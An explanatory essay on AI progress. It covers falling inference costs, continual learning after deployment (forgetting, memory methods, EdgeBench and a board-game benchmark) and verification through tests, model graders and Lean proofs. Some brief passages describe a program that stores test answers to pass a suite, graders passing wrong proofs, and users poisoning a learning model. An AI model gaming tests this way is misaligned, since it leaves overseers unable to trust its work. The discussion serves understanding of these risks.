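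The break-even point depends heavily on the length of the reasoning. If the small model learned to reach the same answers in 5,000 tokens, both models would use the same compute per query, and the small one would use less compute in total at any volume. Epoch AI found a much larger drop in tokens than that on FrontierMath. The small model would also use less in total at any volume if it needed to reason at length on fewer than about 31% of questions and could answer the rest briefly.

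A FLOP of inference also tends to cost more than a FLOP of training, because a chip generating text one token at a time often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. If inference cost three times as much per FLOP, the break-even point would fall to about 17 billion queries.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold through extra training takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. At the low end of that range, the large model's developer would recover the extra training cost after about 1.2 trillion queries.

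### How developers make inference cheaper

Sparse models, or mixtures of experts, can hold a lot of knowledge without using all their parameters for every token. Gundlach and colleagues found that among open models, sparse models offered the best value at high accuracy, while ordinary dense models were cheaper for the least demanding work. The sparse models were also often newer, which may explain part of their lead.

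Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the chips have much less data to move. Accuracy usually falls slightly.

Distillation lets a developer pay to train a large model once, then serve most users a smaller model trained to imitate it. The smaller model can learn from the large model's written reasoning as well as its answers.

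Caching saves the network's intermediate results for text it has already processed, so it costs less for an agent to return to the same long document. *WorkFactory* (2026), which estimates the cost of office tasks, prices cached input separately and apparently assumes that 99.2% of input comes from the cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, caching at that rate would cut the input bill by almost 90%.

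Speculative decoding uses a small model to guess the next several tokens. The large model checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps them up to the first one it rejects. This is faster than having the large model generate tokens one at a time, and the standard version doesn't lower the quality of the output.

### Why the price estimates disagree

Published estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper run from less than twofold a year to 900-fold. They measure different things.

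The highest estimates of how fast prices are falling come from Epoch AI, which tracked the lowest price per token among models that could reach a given benchmark score. That price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of about 50-fold. But a reasoning model can have a lower price per token and still cost more per answer, because it generates many more tokens. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI concedes that this earlier study is not ideal evidence, partly for that reason.

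Gundlach and colleagues multiplied prices by the number of tokens each model used. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the best-value models. After separating out cheaper hardware and stronger competition, they attribute about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms, though *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for this figure. Hardware contributes less. Epoch AI (2026) calculates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023.

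Over the same period, the cost of running the newest models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, as the models got bigger and reasoned for longer. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The cost of matching last year's score can fall even as the cost of getting the best score rises.

In September 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Roodman that counts tokens and uses the cheapest way to reach each score. They estimate that the cost of reaching a given score falls 13-fold per year. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the same score on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 per question with o3 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. Costs fall by an average of 66% a quarter when models have only just reached a given score, and by 32% a quarter two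 years later. Over a year, that is about 75-fold and just under 5-fold. This helps to explain why earlier estimates varied so much, since a study that concentrates on recent achievements will find much faster falls than one that follows old ones.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower fall in prices using the methods that statistical agencies use for computers. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices and estimated what a fixed level of capability cost per token from January 2025 to July 2026. The price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price instead, so half of the total fall came in two months, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The price did not fall between January and July 2026.

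| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, token prices | Cheapest token from a model that reaches a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Cheapest way to reach a given score, tokens counted | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given score among the best-value models | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Typical list price per token at a given capability | 1.7-fold |

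Part of the gap between 13-fold and 1.7-fold arises because Epoch AI tracks what a buyer would pay by always switching to the cheapest model, while Zhu tracks prices across all the models on offer. This can't explain the whole gap, because when Zhu looked only at the cheapest capable models, the price per token fell by just 37% to 57% a year, depending on how capable they had to be. The rest must come from differences in the periods the studies cover, the benchmarks they use and whether they account for the number of tokens used. Companies may also train models on the benchmarks themselves, which would make a fixed score cheaper to reach without making real work cheaper.

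Businesses need to know the price of a completed task, which remains unsettled. Zhu reported a result for it in the first version, in August 2026, but withdrew it in the November revision. The result relied on token counts measured only once, in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had applied to all the earlier months. Those data are consistent with either a rise or a fall in the price per task. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices, too few to confirm or refute the 13-fold figure.

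Something like Epoch AI's rate is believable for a narrow, repetitive task that a small model can handle. It is a poor predictor of what a company will spend if it keeps using the newest model for increasingly hard jobs. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* notes that subscribers feel their credits running out sooner with each new model, even though Anthropic says Opus 5.5 matches the more expensive Fable 5.1 on many tasks and costs less than Opus 5.

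### Does the cost of inference limit progress?

Higher spending on inference contributed to past gains on at least some tests. On GPQA Diamond, it was associated with about half of the measured progress. This is a correlation, since the more expensive models were also better in other ways. The share was smaller for competition maths and software.

Whether to spend more on longer reasoning or on training depends on how many queries the model will answer. A researcher with one hard problem can get a large improvement by paying for longer reasoning. By Ord's figures, tripling the number of tokens helps as much as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. A company that expects to answer a trillion queries would do better to spend on training. Spending on more efficient inference can lower the cost of both answering queries and reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning requires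 the model to write out many trial solutions.

Inference is most plausibly a binding constraint for agents, which work through long documents and many steps. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing capacity for this kind of work, which would raise the price of the best models while everyday users moved to smaller ones that are improving quickly anyway. Supply is also growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute rose 2.6-fold. According to an October estimate listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models. Whether there is enough electricity to run them is a separate problem. Demand may well grow faster than efficiency, though. Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* reports that the consultancy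 Gartner forecasts a more than fivefold rise in the inference cost of an agent's workflow by 2028, despite more efficient models.

Inference has to be cheap for tasks that people want done millions of times a day, and for research in which thousands of agents run experiments around the clock. It can be expensive for a first discovery, because a mathematician needs a proof only once and a few thousand dollars would be a small price for an important one. If prices stopped falling, the most impressive results might keep coming for some time, but far fewer people could afford to use the models behind them.

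## Continual learning after deployment

A language model's weights stop changing when the developer releases it, so it does not improve however many questions it answers. All the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 came from models like this, which means that learning after deployment has contributed almost nothing so far. The argument for it is that a model with fixed weights may never do some jobs well.

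### An assistant six months into a job

Imagine an AI assistant in the accounts department of a building firm. In its first week, the manager explains that one supplier always charges for delivery twice. After six months, a person in the same job would know a hundred such things, and would also have developed an eye for invoices that look wrong. An AI system could improve over the same period in several ways:

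- With in-context learning, the assistant applies the manager's correction for the rest of the session, then loses it.
- With external memory, it writes a note about the supplier, and the surrounding software puts that note into its context next time. The fact survives. The eye for odd invoices survives only as far as the assistant can put it into words.
- With periodic retraining, the developer collects records from many customers, trains a new version and releases it. The assistant improves on release day, then stays the same until the next one.
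- With continual learning, it gains lasting knowledge and skill from the work as it goes along, and keeps what it could do before, such as reading French or calculating VAT.

Sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner gains from each example, is a separate property. An assistant that the manager has to correct only once is more sample-efficient than one she has to correct a thousand times, wherever it stores the lesson. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel uses a figure of one millionth of human sample efficiency for models in training. The optimists he argues against reply that training happens only once, and that users care about how fast a model learns within a session, a speed that keeps improving.

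Researchers disagree about whether continual learning has to happen in a model's weights. Patel's definition requires this, but the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, defines it as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. That would include an assistant that gets steadily better by keeping good notes. People using different definitions can therefore disagree about whether the maker of the same product has solved continual learning.

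### Why networks forget

A network has no separate place for each thing it knows. The same weights serve many tasks, so training on a new task can change weights that an old one depends on. The effect appears even in a network with two weights:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Task A has the input (1, 0) and the correct answer 1. Task B has the input (1, 1) and the correct answer 3. Both weights start at zero. Training on A raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0, because w₂ has no effect on the answer to A. The network's first answer to B is therefore 1, which is 2 too low. Both weights affect B equally, so training on B raises each by 1, to w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The network now answers B correctly, but its answer to A has changed from 1 to 2, which is wrong.

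Weights of 1 and 2 solve both tasks, but training missed that solution because it measured only the error on B. Researchers call the large-scale version catastrophic forgetting, though they first saw it in tiny models more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

Catastrophic forgetting may erase less than its name suggests. Lampinen cites several studies in which performance on an old task collapsed but the network's early layers kept information about it, so retraining the output layers recovered the task fairly easily. Theory still lags behind these experiments. The field lacked a good explanation of when and why sequential training fails, so *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2026) offers a statistical-mechanics account for deep, wide networks.

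Networks can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of image tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. It scored 89% on an early task and 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a simple linear model. The accounts assistant might lose its French through forgetting, but loss of plasticity would leave it unable to learn about a new supplier in month six.

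### Replay, penalties and separate weights

Replay mixes old examples into the new training. If training alternates between A and B in the two-weight network, the weights settle at 1 and 2. AI companies use a version of replay when they update a model, but they have to keep the old data and spend compute training on it again.

A second approach penalises changes to important weights. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017. While training on B, the algorithm minimises

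loss = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the ordinary error on task B. θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of training on A. Fᵢ estimates how much A depends on that weight. It is the squared rate at which the log-probability of the answers changes with the weight, averaged over A's data. λ sets how strongly to protect A.

In the two-weight network, F is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. The penalty therefore pulls w₁ back towards 1 and leaves w₂ free to move, and the total loss reaches zero at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. The method needs no old data once it has the F values. But it scores each weight separately, even though weights work in combination. After many tasks, the accumulated penalties also leave the network little freedom to learn.

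Developers can also confine new learning to a small set of weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the base model and trains a few added weights. This works for small changes but not wholesale ones, according to Transformer, which compares the added weights to sticky notes on a cookbook. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a small language model a large table of memory slots, of which each token uses only a few, and updated only the slots that the new facts activated unusually strongly. After learning the facts, the model scored 11% lower on an older set of questions, compared with 71% lower with LoRA and 89% lower with ordinary fine-tuning. Lin has since co-founded Engram, a start-up that aims to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights so that the model has a long-serving employee's understanding of the company, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*.

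Continual backpropagation, from Dohare and Sutton's group, is a remedy for lost plasticity. The algorithm tracks how useful each unit in the network is during training. Every so often it resets a few of the least useful units to random values and protects them from another reset for a while, so they have time to become useful. This gives the network a steady supply of unspecialised units like those it had at the start.

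### Newer methods for language models

Self-distillation relies on models' ability to learn well in context. The developer takes two copies of a model and gives one, the teacher, a question along with a document or worked example. The other, the student, gets only the question. Training then adjusts the student until its next-token probabilities match the teacher's, which transfers what the teacher learned from its context into the student's weights. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported in early 2026 that a model trained this way on its own attempts learned new skills better than one fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, and forgot much less. A plausible reason is that the teacher is the same model, so its probabilities differ from the student's mainly where the new information matters, and training leaves the student's other behavior unchanged.

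In test-time training, a model keeps taking small training steps on the text it is reading, so it can store a long document in some of its weights instead of in a cache that grows with the text. Arnuv Tandon and colleagues tested this in 2025 with models of 3 billion parameters. At a context of 128,000 tokens, their method ran 2.7 times as fast as ordinary attention and predicted text about as well. The updates last only for the current document, so the method is a more efficient way to handle a long context. It would not help the accounts assistant in month six unless someone kept the changed weights.

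Google's Titans design, from December 2024, takes a similar approach. A small memory module updates its own weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, extends the idea to a hierarchy in which fast layers change immediately while slow layers stay stable. Its test model, HOPE, had between 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters and beat standard transformers on several benchmarks.

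Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that HOPE was no breakthrough and that its method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less." The tests didn't measure whether HOPE could learn new skills in realistic settings, and it still needed people to supply neatly packaged data. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, doubted that his results were enough to solve the problem.

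*An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes a result published in November 2026, in which a team led by Jiajun Fan gave a 27-billion-parameter open model access to its own weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems. The model found an internal direction that separated its finished answers from those that ran out of tokens, and weakened that direction. Accuracy rose by 6.6 points on 490 problems the model had never seen. The gain is real, but it seems to come more from rambling less than from learning new mathematics.

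None of these experiments comes close to the conditions of a frontier model serving millions of people for months. But they show that forgetting depends heavily on how a developer trains the model, so it looks more like an engineering problem than a fundamental limit.

### Patel's argument

Patel's case for continual learning is probably the most widely discussed. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Reinforcement learning works best where a model can rehearse the same task thousands of times, and much valuable work, such as building a business or winning a court case, doesn't allow that.
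2. The information that such work requires comes out only on the job.
3. What a model picks up in a session disappears when the session ends, and its context can't keep growing as it serves more and more users.
4. Therefore, the weights have to learn from deployment.

He adds that 30 to 50% of an AI company's compute goes to inference, and that hardly any of it currently helps improve the model.

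No one expects developers to be able to simulate the 1948 Texas Senate race, one of Patel's examples, to train a model. AI companies are betting that they won't need to, because a model trained in enough different settings will learn to solve problems in general and work out unfamiliar jobs as it goes. Patel calls this an open empirical question but doubts it will happen. He cites Amodei's remark that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when it serves long ones, and infers that skill doesn't transfer well even from short tasks to long ones. This evidence is weak, as Patel partly admits, because the remark was about context length rather than task length.

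Patel's earlier post, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), makes a different argument, based on AI companies paying experts to build environments where models practice using web browsers and Excel. Patel argues that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and that if they aren't, human-level AI is not imminent. But a company might reasonably teach Excel once during training even if its models could learn it at work, since every customer would otherwise pay for the same lessons. Patel concedes this for common tools, but thinks this reasoning doesn't apply to company-specific knowledge, which most jobs require a lot of.

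Patel illustrates this with a dinner conversation. A biologist's job included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, and an AI researcher said this was a textbook problem that they could easily train a model to solve. Patel answers that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each small part of their job, in each laboratory, with each way of preparing slides. I think this is the best part of his case. It supports the claim that much useful information appears only on the job, whatever one thinks of his forecasts.

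Frequent retraining is a serious alternative to having each assistant learn immediately from its own work, though it still relies on information from deployment. A commenter on Patel's December post suggests that companies could update their models every month or week. Even if a model needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person, tens of thousands of copies could collect it together. To match a person's six months of experience, or about 125 working days, the model would need 125,000 days' worth, which 10,000 copies could accumulate in under two weeks.

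This works for jobs that thousands of companies have in common, if someone can tell which copies did well. It doesn't work for rare events, and the commenter concedes that nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. It also doesn't help much with the building firm's supplier, whom no other copy has met. Patel likes a version of the idea, which he credits to Beren Millidge, in which agents do jobs and bring what they learn back to a central model. He expects diminishing returns, since the millionth consultant will rarely see something important that the others missed.

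### Longer contexts and better notes

The premise that models lose what they learn when a session ends is the one that better engineering could most easily overturn. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, argues that context and memory notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, goes further in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He argues that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI is on, and that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free." Zvi likewise thinks that AI could transform the economy even if models' capacity for continual learning stays roughly where it is.

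Six months of work is a lot to fit into a context window. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 1,000 working hours gets through 15 million words, or about 20 million tokens, which is ten times the largest windows that Transformer mentions. At the rate Hassabis gives for live video, the same 1,000 hours would take 3 billion tokens. An employee forgets most of this, and good notes could be far shorter than the experience behind them, but how much of a skill notes can capture is an open question.

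*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* raises a deeper objection in the discussion below the post. Learning from context can only select among ideas that the weights can already represent, so if the right idea isn't among them, a longer context won't help. This may be true for some discoveries. But frozen models produced the mathematical results of 2026, so even if such a limit exists, they can still discover a lot.

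*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research group, tests what a model with frozen weights can learn within a long session. It has 134 tasks, from software engineering to reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal, and human experts spent an average of 57 hours on each. An agent gets at least 12 hours per task, can run its own tests, and can submit work to a hidden judge for a score. To check whether scores rose through learning or just through lucky attempts, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks and compared one continuous run with the best of six fresh two-hour attempts. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the fresh attempts 36.1, so accumulated experience added about 7 points.

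A longer context window also helped. On 42 tasks, increasing the window from 200,000 tokens to a million raised the score by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve, even though the agent could store notes in files in both cases. This supports the case for longer contexts. It also fits a finding from Continual Learning Bench, a smaller test that the data company Snorkel AI describes on its site, that plain in-context learning still beats more elaborate memory systems.

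But progress slows sharply. Across all the tasks, Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve, and gained only 0.4 points in the last two hours. The researchers fit the average score over time with the same kind of S-curve, rising towards a ceiling, that Khatri and colleagues used for reinforcement learning. It fits extremely well, but three other S-curves fit almost as well, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact formula. The ceiling is what matters for the accounts assistant, because six months of practice in one session won't make it an expert if the practice stops helping after a day or two.

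### Do models improve with practice?

*EdgeBench* measures learning speed as the number of points a model gains in its first two hours. On 18 tasks where models started from similar scores, learning speed rose about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to the paper's trend line, it doubled roughly every three months. Newer models also turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, so the gain didn't come only from submitting more often.

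*EdgeBench* is probably the source of a claim that has circulated among investors, that the newest models learned on the job almost twice as fast as models from three months earlier. Cook makes the claim in *The New Scaling Law*, a note for the investment firm Coatue, and attributes it to an unnamed "new study", but the measure and the rate both match *EdgeBench*. The result doesn't establish the shift from pretraining to continual learning that the note describes. The weights in *EdgeBench* never change, and whatever an agent learns goes into its context and files. Each faster learner was a new model that a developer had trained in the usual way, so the result is better evidence for Lambert's view than for Patel's.

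The trend also covers less than eight months, and models with similar starting scores may not have similar knowledge. A model that already knew more about signal processing might fail its first attempt at the gravitational-wave task for some trivial reason, then improve quickly without learning much.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* comes closer to practice. Models play an obscure card-based board game ten times and can score up to 21 objectives. A model's final score is the better of its last two games. It can carry lessons from one game to the next only through notes and automatic summaries. To measure learning, Epoch AI compares this score with the same model's score when it plays only two games, both of which count.

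In July 2026, the learning scores were indistinguishable from zero or negative, and an outside auditor found that the agents filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions in them. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra games in one setting, and other frontier models gained two or three. The auditor argued that the set-up held models back, and Epoch AI agrees that it probably doesn't measure the most they could learn. When Epoch AI extended some runs to 18 games, the additional practice had little effect.

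GPT-6 Astra also did better than the median human player, but that does not show that it learned well, because a model can be strong at a game on its first attempt and still learn little from later ones. Its jump in score came from a card that bypasses much of the game's strategy. The best human player had also exploited this card, and Epoch AI has since banned it.

The notes in these tests cover one game or one project. An accounts assistant would need notes on hundreds of overlapping subjects and would have to revise them as suppliers and rules changed. Coding agents already struggle with an easier version of this problem. Parth Asawa, who works on Continual Learning Bench, told Snorkel AI that coding agents explore the same code from scratch in each new session, whereas a person no longer needs to after one or two tasks.

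### What happened to the prediction for 2026

In August 2025, Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning was another problem "not as difficult as it seems." His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, written outside the company, argues that models already have superhuman memory in their weights and in their context, and lack only a pathway between the two. It says recent research suggests that this pathway may be closer than people assume.

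By early December 2026, there was no sign that Douglas's prediction had come true. No leading company appeared to have released a general-purpose model that keeps learning from its users by updating its weights. "Satisfying" is vague enough that Douglas could cite the rapid improvement in note-taking, but it would be generous to call the problem "solved" on the basis of gains of two to five objectives in a board game.

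Patel's forecast from December 2025 looks better so far. He expected gradual progress. Companies would release early versions in 2026 and call them continual learning, but human-level ability would take another 5 to 10 years. He also expected competitors to copy any breakthrough quickly, which would keep the first company from dominating the market.

### Sutton and Javed's big world

Sutton thinks the phrase "continual learning" is redundant, because all learning is continual. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn constantly from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can hold only an approximation of it and has to keep updating that approximation. They call this the big world hypothesis.

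Even in a world that stays the same, an agent can gain from continual learning if it is too small to store everything it needs to know. Suppose the truth is the curve y = x², and the agent has room to store only a straight line. The least-squares line for values of x from 0 to 10 is y = 10x − 16.7, which is off by 8.3 at the midpoint and by 16.7 at each end. An agent that keeps adjusting its line to suit its current position can be far more accurate. Near x = 3 it can use y = 6x − 9, which is off by only 0.25 at x = 3.5.

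This gives a reason to expect continual learning to remain useful however large models get, because they will always be much smaller than the world. It doesn't show that the updates have to go into the weights. A frozen model that reads about its current surroundings is also adjusting its approximation, and a larger model can store a curve where a smaller one stored a line. Sutton and Javed also need to show that context is too small or too shallow for this adjustment, so the dispute again depends on how much a model can learn from notes in its context.

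Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. Results on long series of image tasks make it credible that these ideas can preserve plasticity, but they don't show that a large language model would keep its old knowledge. Oak Lab's target, a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, is far beyond any published system.

LeCun, Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik share the complaint but propose a different design in a March 2026 paper. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, one component would learn by observing, a second by acting, and a third would decide when to use each. Human engineers currently do the third component's work by choosing the data and running the retraining.

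### Does continual learning compete with scale?

Scale seems to reduce forgetting. Lampinen reports that wider networks forget less on sequences of visual tasks, partly because the updates for different tasks interfere less with each other. Pretrained models also forget less than models trained from scratch, and this benefit grows with model size. Developers train language models in stages on very different material, and he argues that this wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the previous one. He thinks the field misled itself for years by studying forgetting in small networks.

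Transformer, on the other hand, mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more. Both could be right, because a larger model starts with more ability. If its score on an old test falls from 80 to 70 while a small model's falls from 40 to 34, the larger model has lost more points (10 against 6) but a smaller share of its ability (12.5% against 15%). The larger model is still the better one for an employer because it scores 70 after the drop.

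The larger a model is, the more expensive it is to give every customer different weights. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, so separate copies for 1,000 companies would need 2 petabytes. Running them would also be expensive, because a chip could no longer load each weight once and use it for many customers at the same time, as it normally does. Small add-ons such as LoRA avoid most of this cost, but they limit how much the model can learn. Lampinen expects frequent updating to become more practical as smaller models reach a given level of performance. Hooker (2026), in *Gradient-Free Continual Learning*, describes what to store in the weights and what to store outside them as one of the most promising research questions.

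Model scale and continual learning compete for research time and serving capacity, but a developer who wants a model that learns after deployment probably wants to start from a large, well-pretrained one. This fits the evidence that more capable models take better notes in Epoch AI's game and newer ones learn faster in *EdgeBench*, although neither test separates the effect of size from that of better training.

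How much progress depends on continual learning also varies with the goal. Lampinen points out that a mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model, but the model may still find something new in it. Models could keep producing results in mathematics and coding even if they never learned after release. The largest loss would be in jobs that depend on long experience of one workplace, where companies would still have to rely on people or very good notes.

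### Privacy, poisoned data and re-testing

A model that learned from the building firm's invoices might reveal the firm's prices to a competitor using the same weights. Separate weights would prevent this, but they have the drawback already described. The firm could also ask the developer to erase what the model had learned. This is harder than deleting a note, because removing one fact from billions of weights without damaging anything else is still a research problem.

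Users could teach a model that keeps learning after deployment the wrong things, by accident or on purpose. Transformer notes that if every piece of feedback changed the weights, bad actors could easily make a model racist. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launch after it picked up abusive language from Twitter users.

Testing is the harder problem for developers. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, points out that many current methods for evaluating and aligning models assume one fixed base model. The computer scientist Yejin Choi similarly warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid once a model keeps learning. A developer could collect lessons from deployment, train on them in batches, and test each new version before release. Monthly batches would leave a few weeks for testing,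 which is tight but possible. If the weights changed after every conversation, the developer would have no finished version to test.

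## Proofs, tests and reviewers as sources of verification

A developer can test a new version of a model only if a person or a program can tell good answers from bad ones. Reinforcement learning requires the same judgment for every attempt the model makes, and people need it before they can rely on the finished work. The case for verification is that these judgments have become the scarce input, because models can now produce far more proofs and programs than people can check.

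### Four ways to check an answer

Suppose a model writes a program that sorts lists of numbers. A test suite runs the program on 50 lists and compares the output with the right answers. This takes a fraction of a second and shows that the program works on those 50 lists, but a program that had stored the 50 answers would also pass. A formal proof can cover every possible list, though someone first has to write down exactly what "sorted" means.

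A second model can read the program and grade it without a specification. This also works for essays and business plans, but the grade doesn't guarantee that the work is good. A human expert might notice that the customer never needed a sorting program, but experts are slow, expensive and in short supply.

| | What a pass establishes | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The stated claim follows from the axioms | Writing the specification and finding the proof | The stated claim isn't what people wanted |
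| Test suite | The program works on the tested inputs | Writing the tests | Errors on other inputs, or a program built to pass the tests |
| Model as grader | Another model found the work convincing | Inference compute | Plausible mistakes, especially ones the grader would make itself |
| Human reviewer | An expert found the work convincing | Hours of skilled time | Missed errors and long queues |

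Even a small grading error rate can do a lot of damage in training when correct proofs are rare. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a hard theorem on each attempt, and tries 1,000 times. On average, it writes one correct proof and 999 wrong ones. A grader that wrongly passes 1% of bad proofs lets through about ten of them, so about ten of the eleven proofs that training reinforces are wrong. On an easy theorem that the model proves half the time, the same grader passes about five bad proofs and 500 good ones. The grader's passes are therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where the developer most wants the model to improve. A proof checker avoids this problem if both the checker and the theorem statement are correct.

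### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify software, and mathematicians later adopted it. They have built a large shared library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib.

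Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, introduces it with the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. With Mathlib loaded, one way to write this is:

```
def IsOdd (a : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, a = 2 * k + 1

theorem isOdd_square (n : Nat) (h : IsOdd n) : IsOdd (n * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  exact ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, by rw [hk]; ring⟩
```

The first line defines an odd number as one that equals 2k + 1 for some natural number k. The next line states the theorem: if n is odd, an assumption that the code labels h, then n × n is odd. The proof comes after "by". Its first step takes the k that h supplies. To show that n × n is odd, the proof then has to produce a number m for which n × n = 2m + 1, and it offers 2k² + 2k. The last part replaces n with 2k + 1 and calls `ring`, a command for routine algebra, to confirm that

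(2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1

If the author had offered 2k² + k instead, Lean would have rejected the proof. For n = 3, where k is 1, that proof would require 9 to equal 7.

Commands such as `ring` are complicated programs, and any of them could contain a bug. Lean therefore requires each command to build a complete proof in a very basic logical language, and a small program called the kernel checks that proof against a short list of rules. A reader who trusts the kernel and understands the statement doesn't have to trust the author, whether the author is a person or a language model.

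But Lean has had bugs too. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits showed Lean marking a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked (*A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. The usual protection is to run an important proof through several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, since these are unlikely to share a bug.

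### Propose, check, reinforce

The best-known system to learn from checked proofs is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with the help of a separate geometry program. Nature published the paper in November 2025, according to the timeline of the Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean. AlphaProof's training worked roughly like this:

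1. A language model translated about a million maths problems from ordinary language into tens of millions of Lean statements. Some translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a statement that the system can try to prove or disprove.
2. A neural network proposed proof steps, and a search program followed up the most promising ones.
3. Lean checked each step.
4. Training made the steps in successful proofs more likely. The improved network could then prove harder statements, and those proofs became new training material.

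For the hardest Olympiad problems, AlphaProof also generated many variations of each problem and trained on them before returning to the original. It solved three of the six problems. People had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, in 2025, an unreleased general-purpose model from OpenAI reached gold-medal standard without Lean. It solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits and with no tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three former medallists graded them.

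That result showed that formal proof wasn't necessary at Olympiad level. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently pointed out the obstacle to scoring long written proofs during training: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." OpenAI evidently found a way around this, but hasn't explained how.

### The mathematics of 2026

OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They came from an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the success rate was about 9%. The average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive reasoning service.

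About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the original 722 manuscripts over a sign error the day after publishing them, leaving the 719 in the title, and has revised 14 others. Those corrections affect only about 2% of the collection, but OpenAI says some of the unformalised results could have problems, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports.

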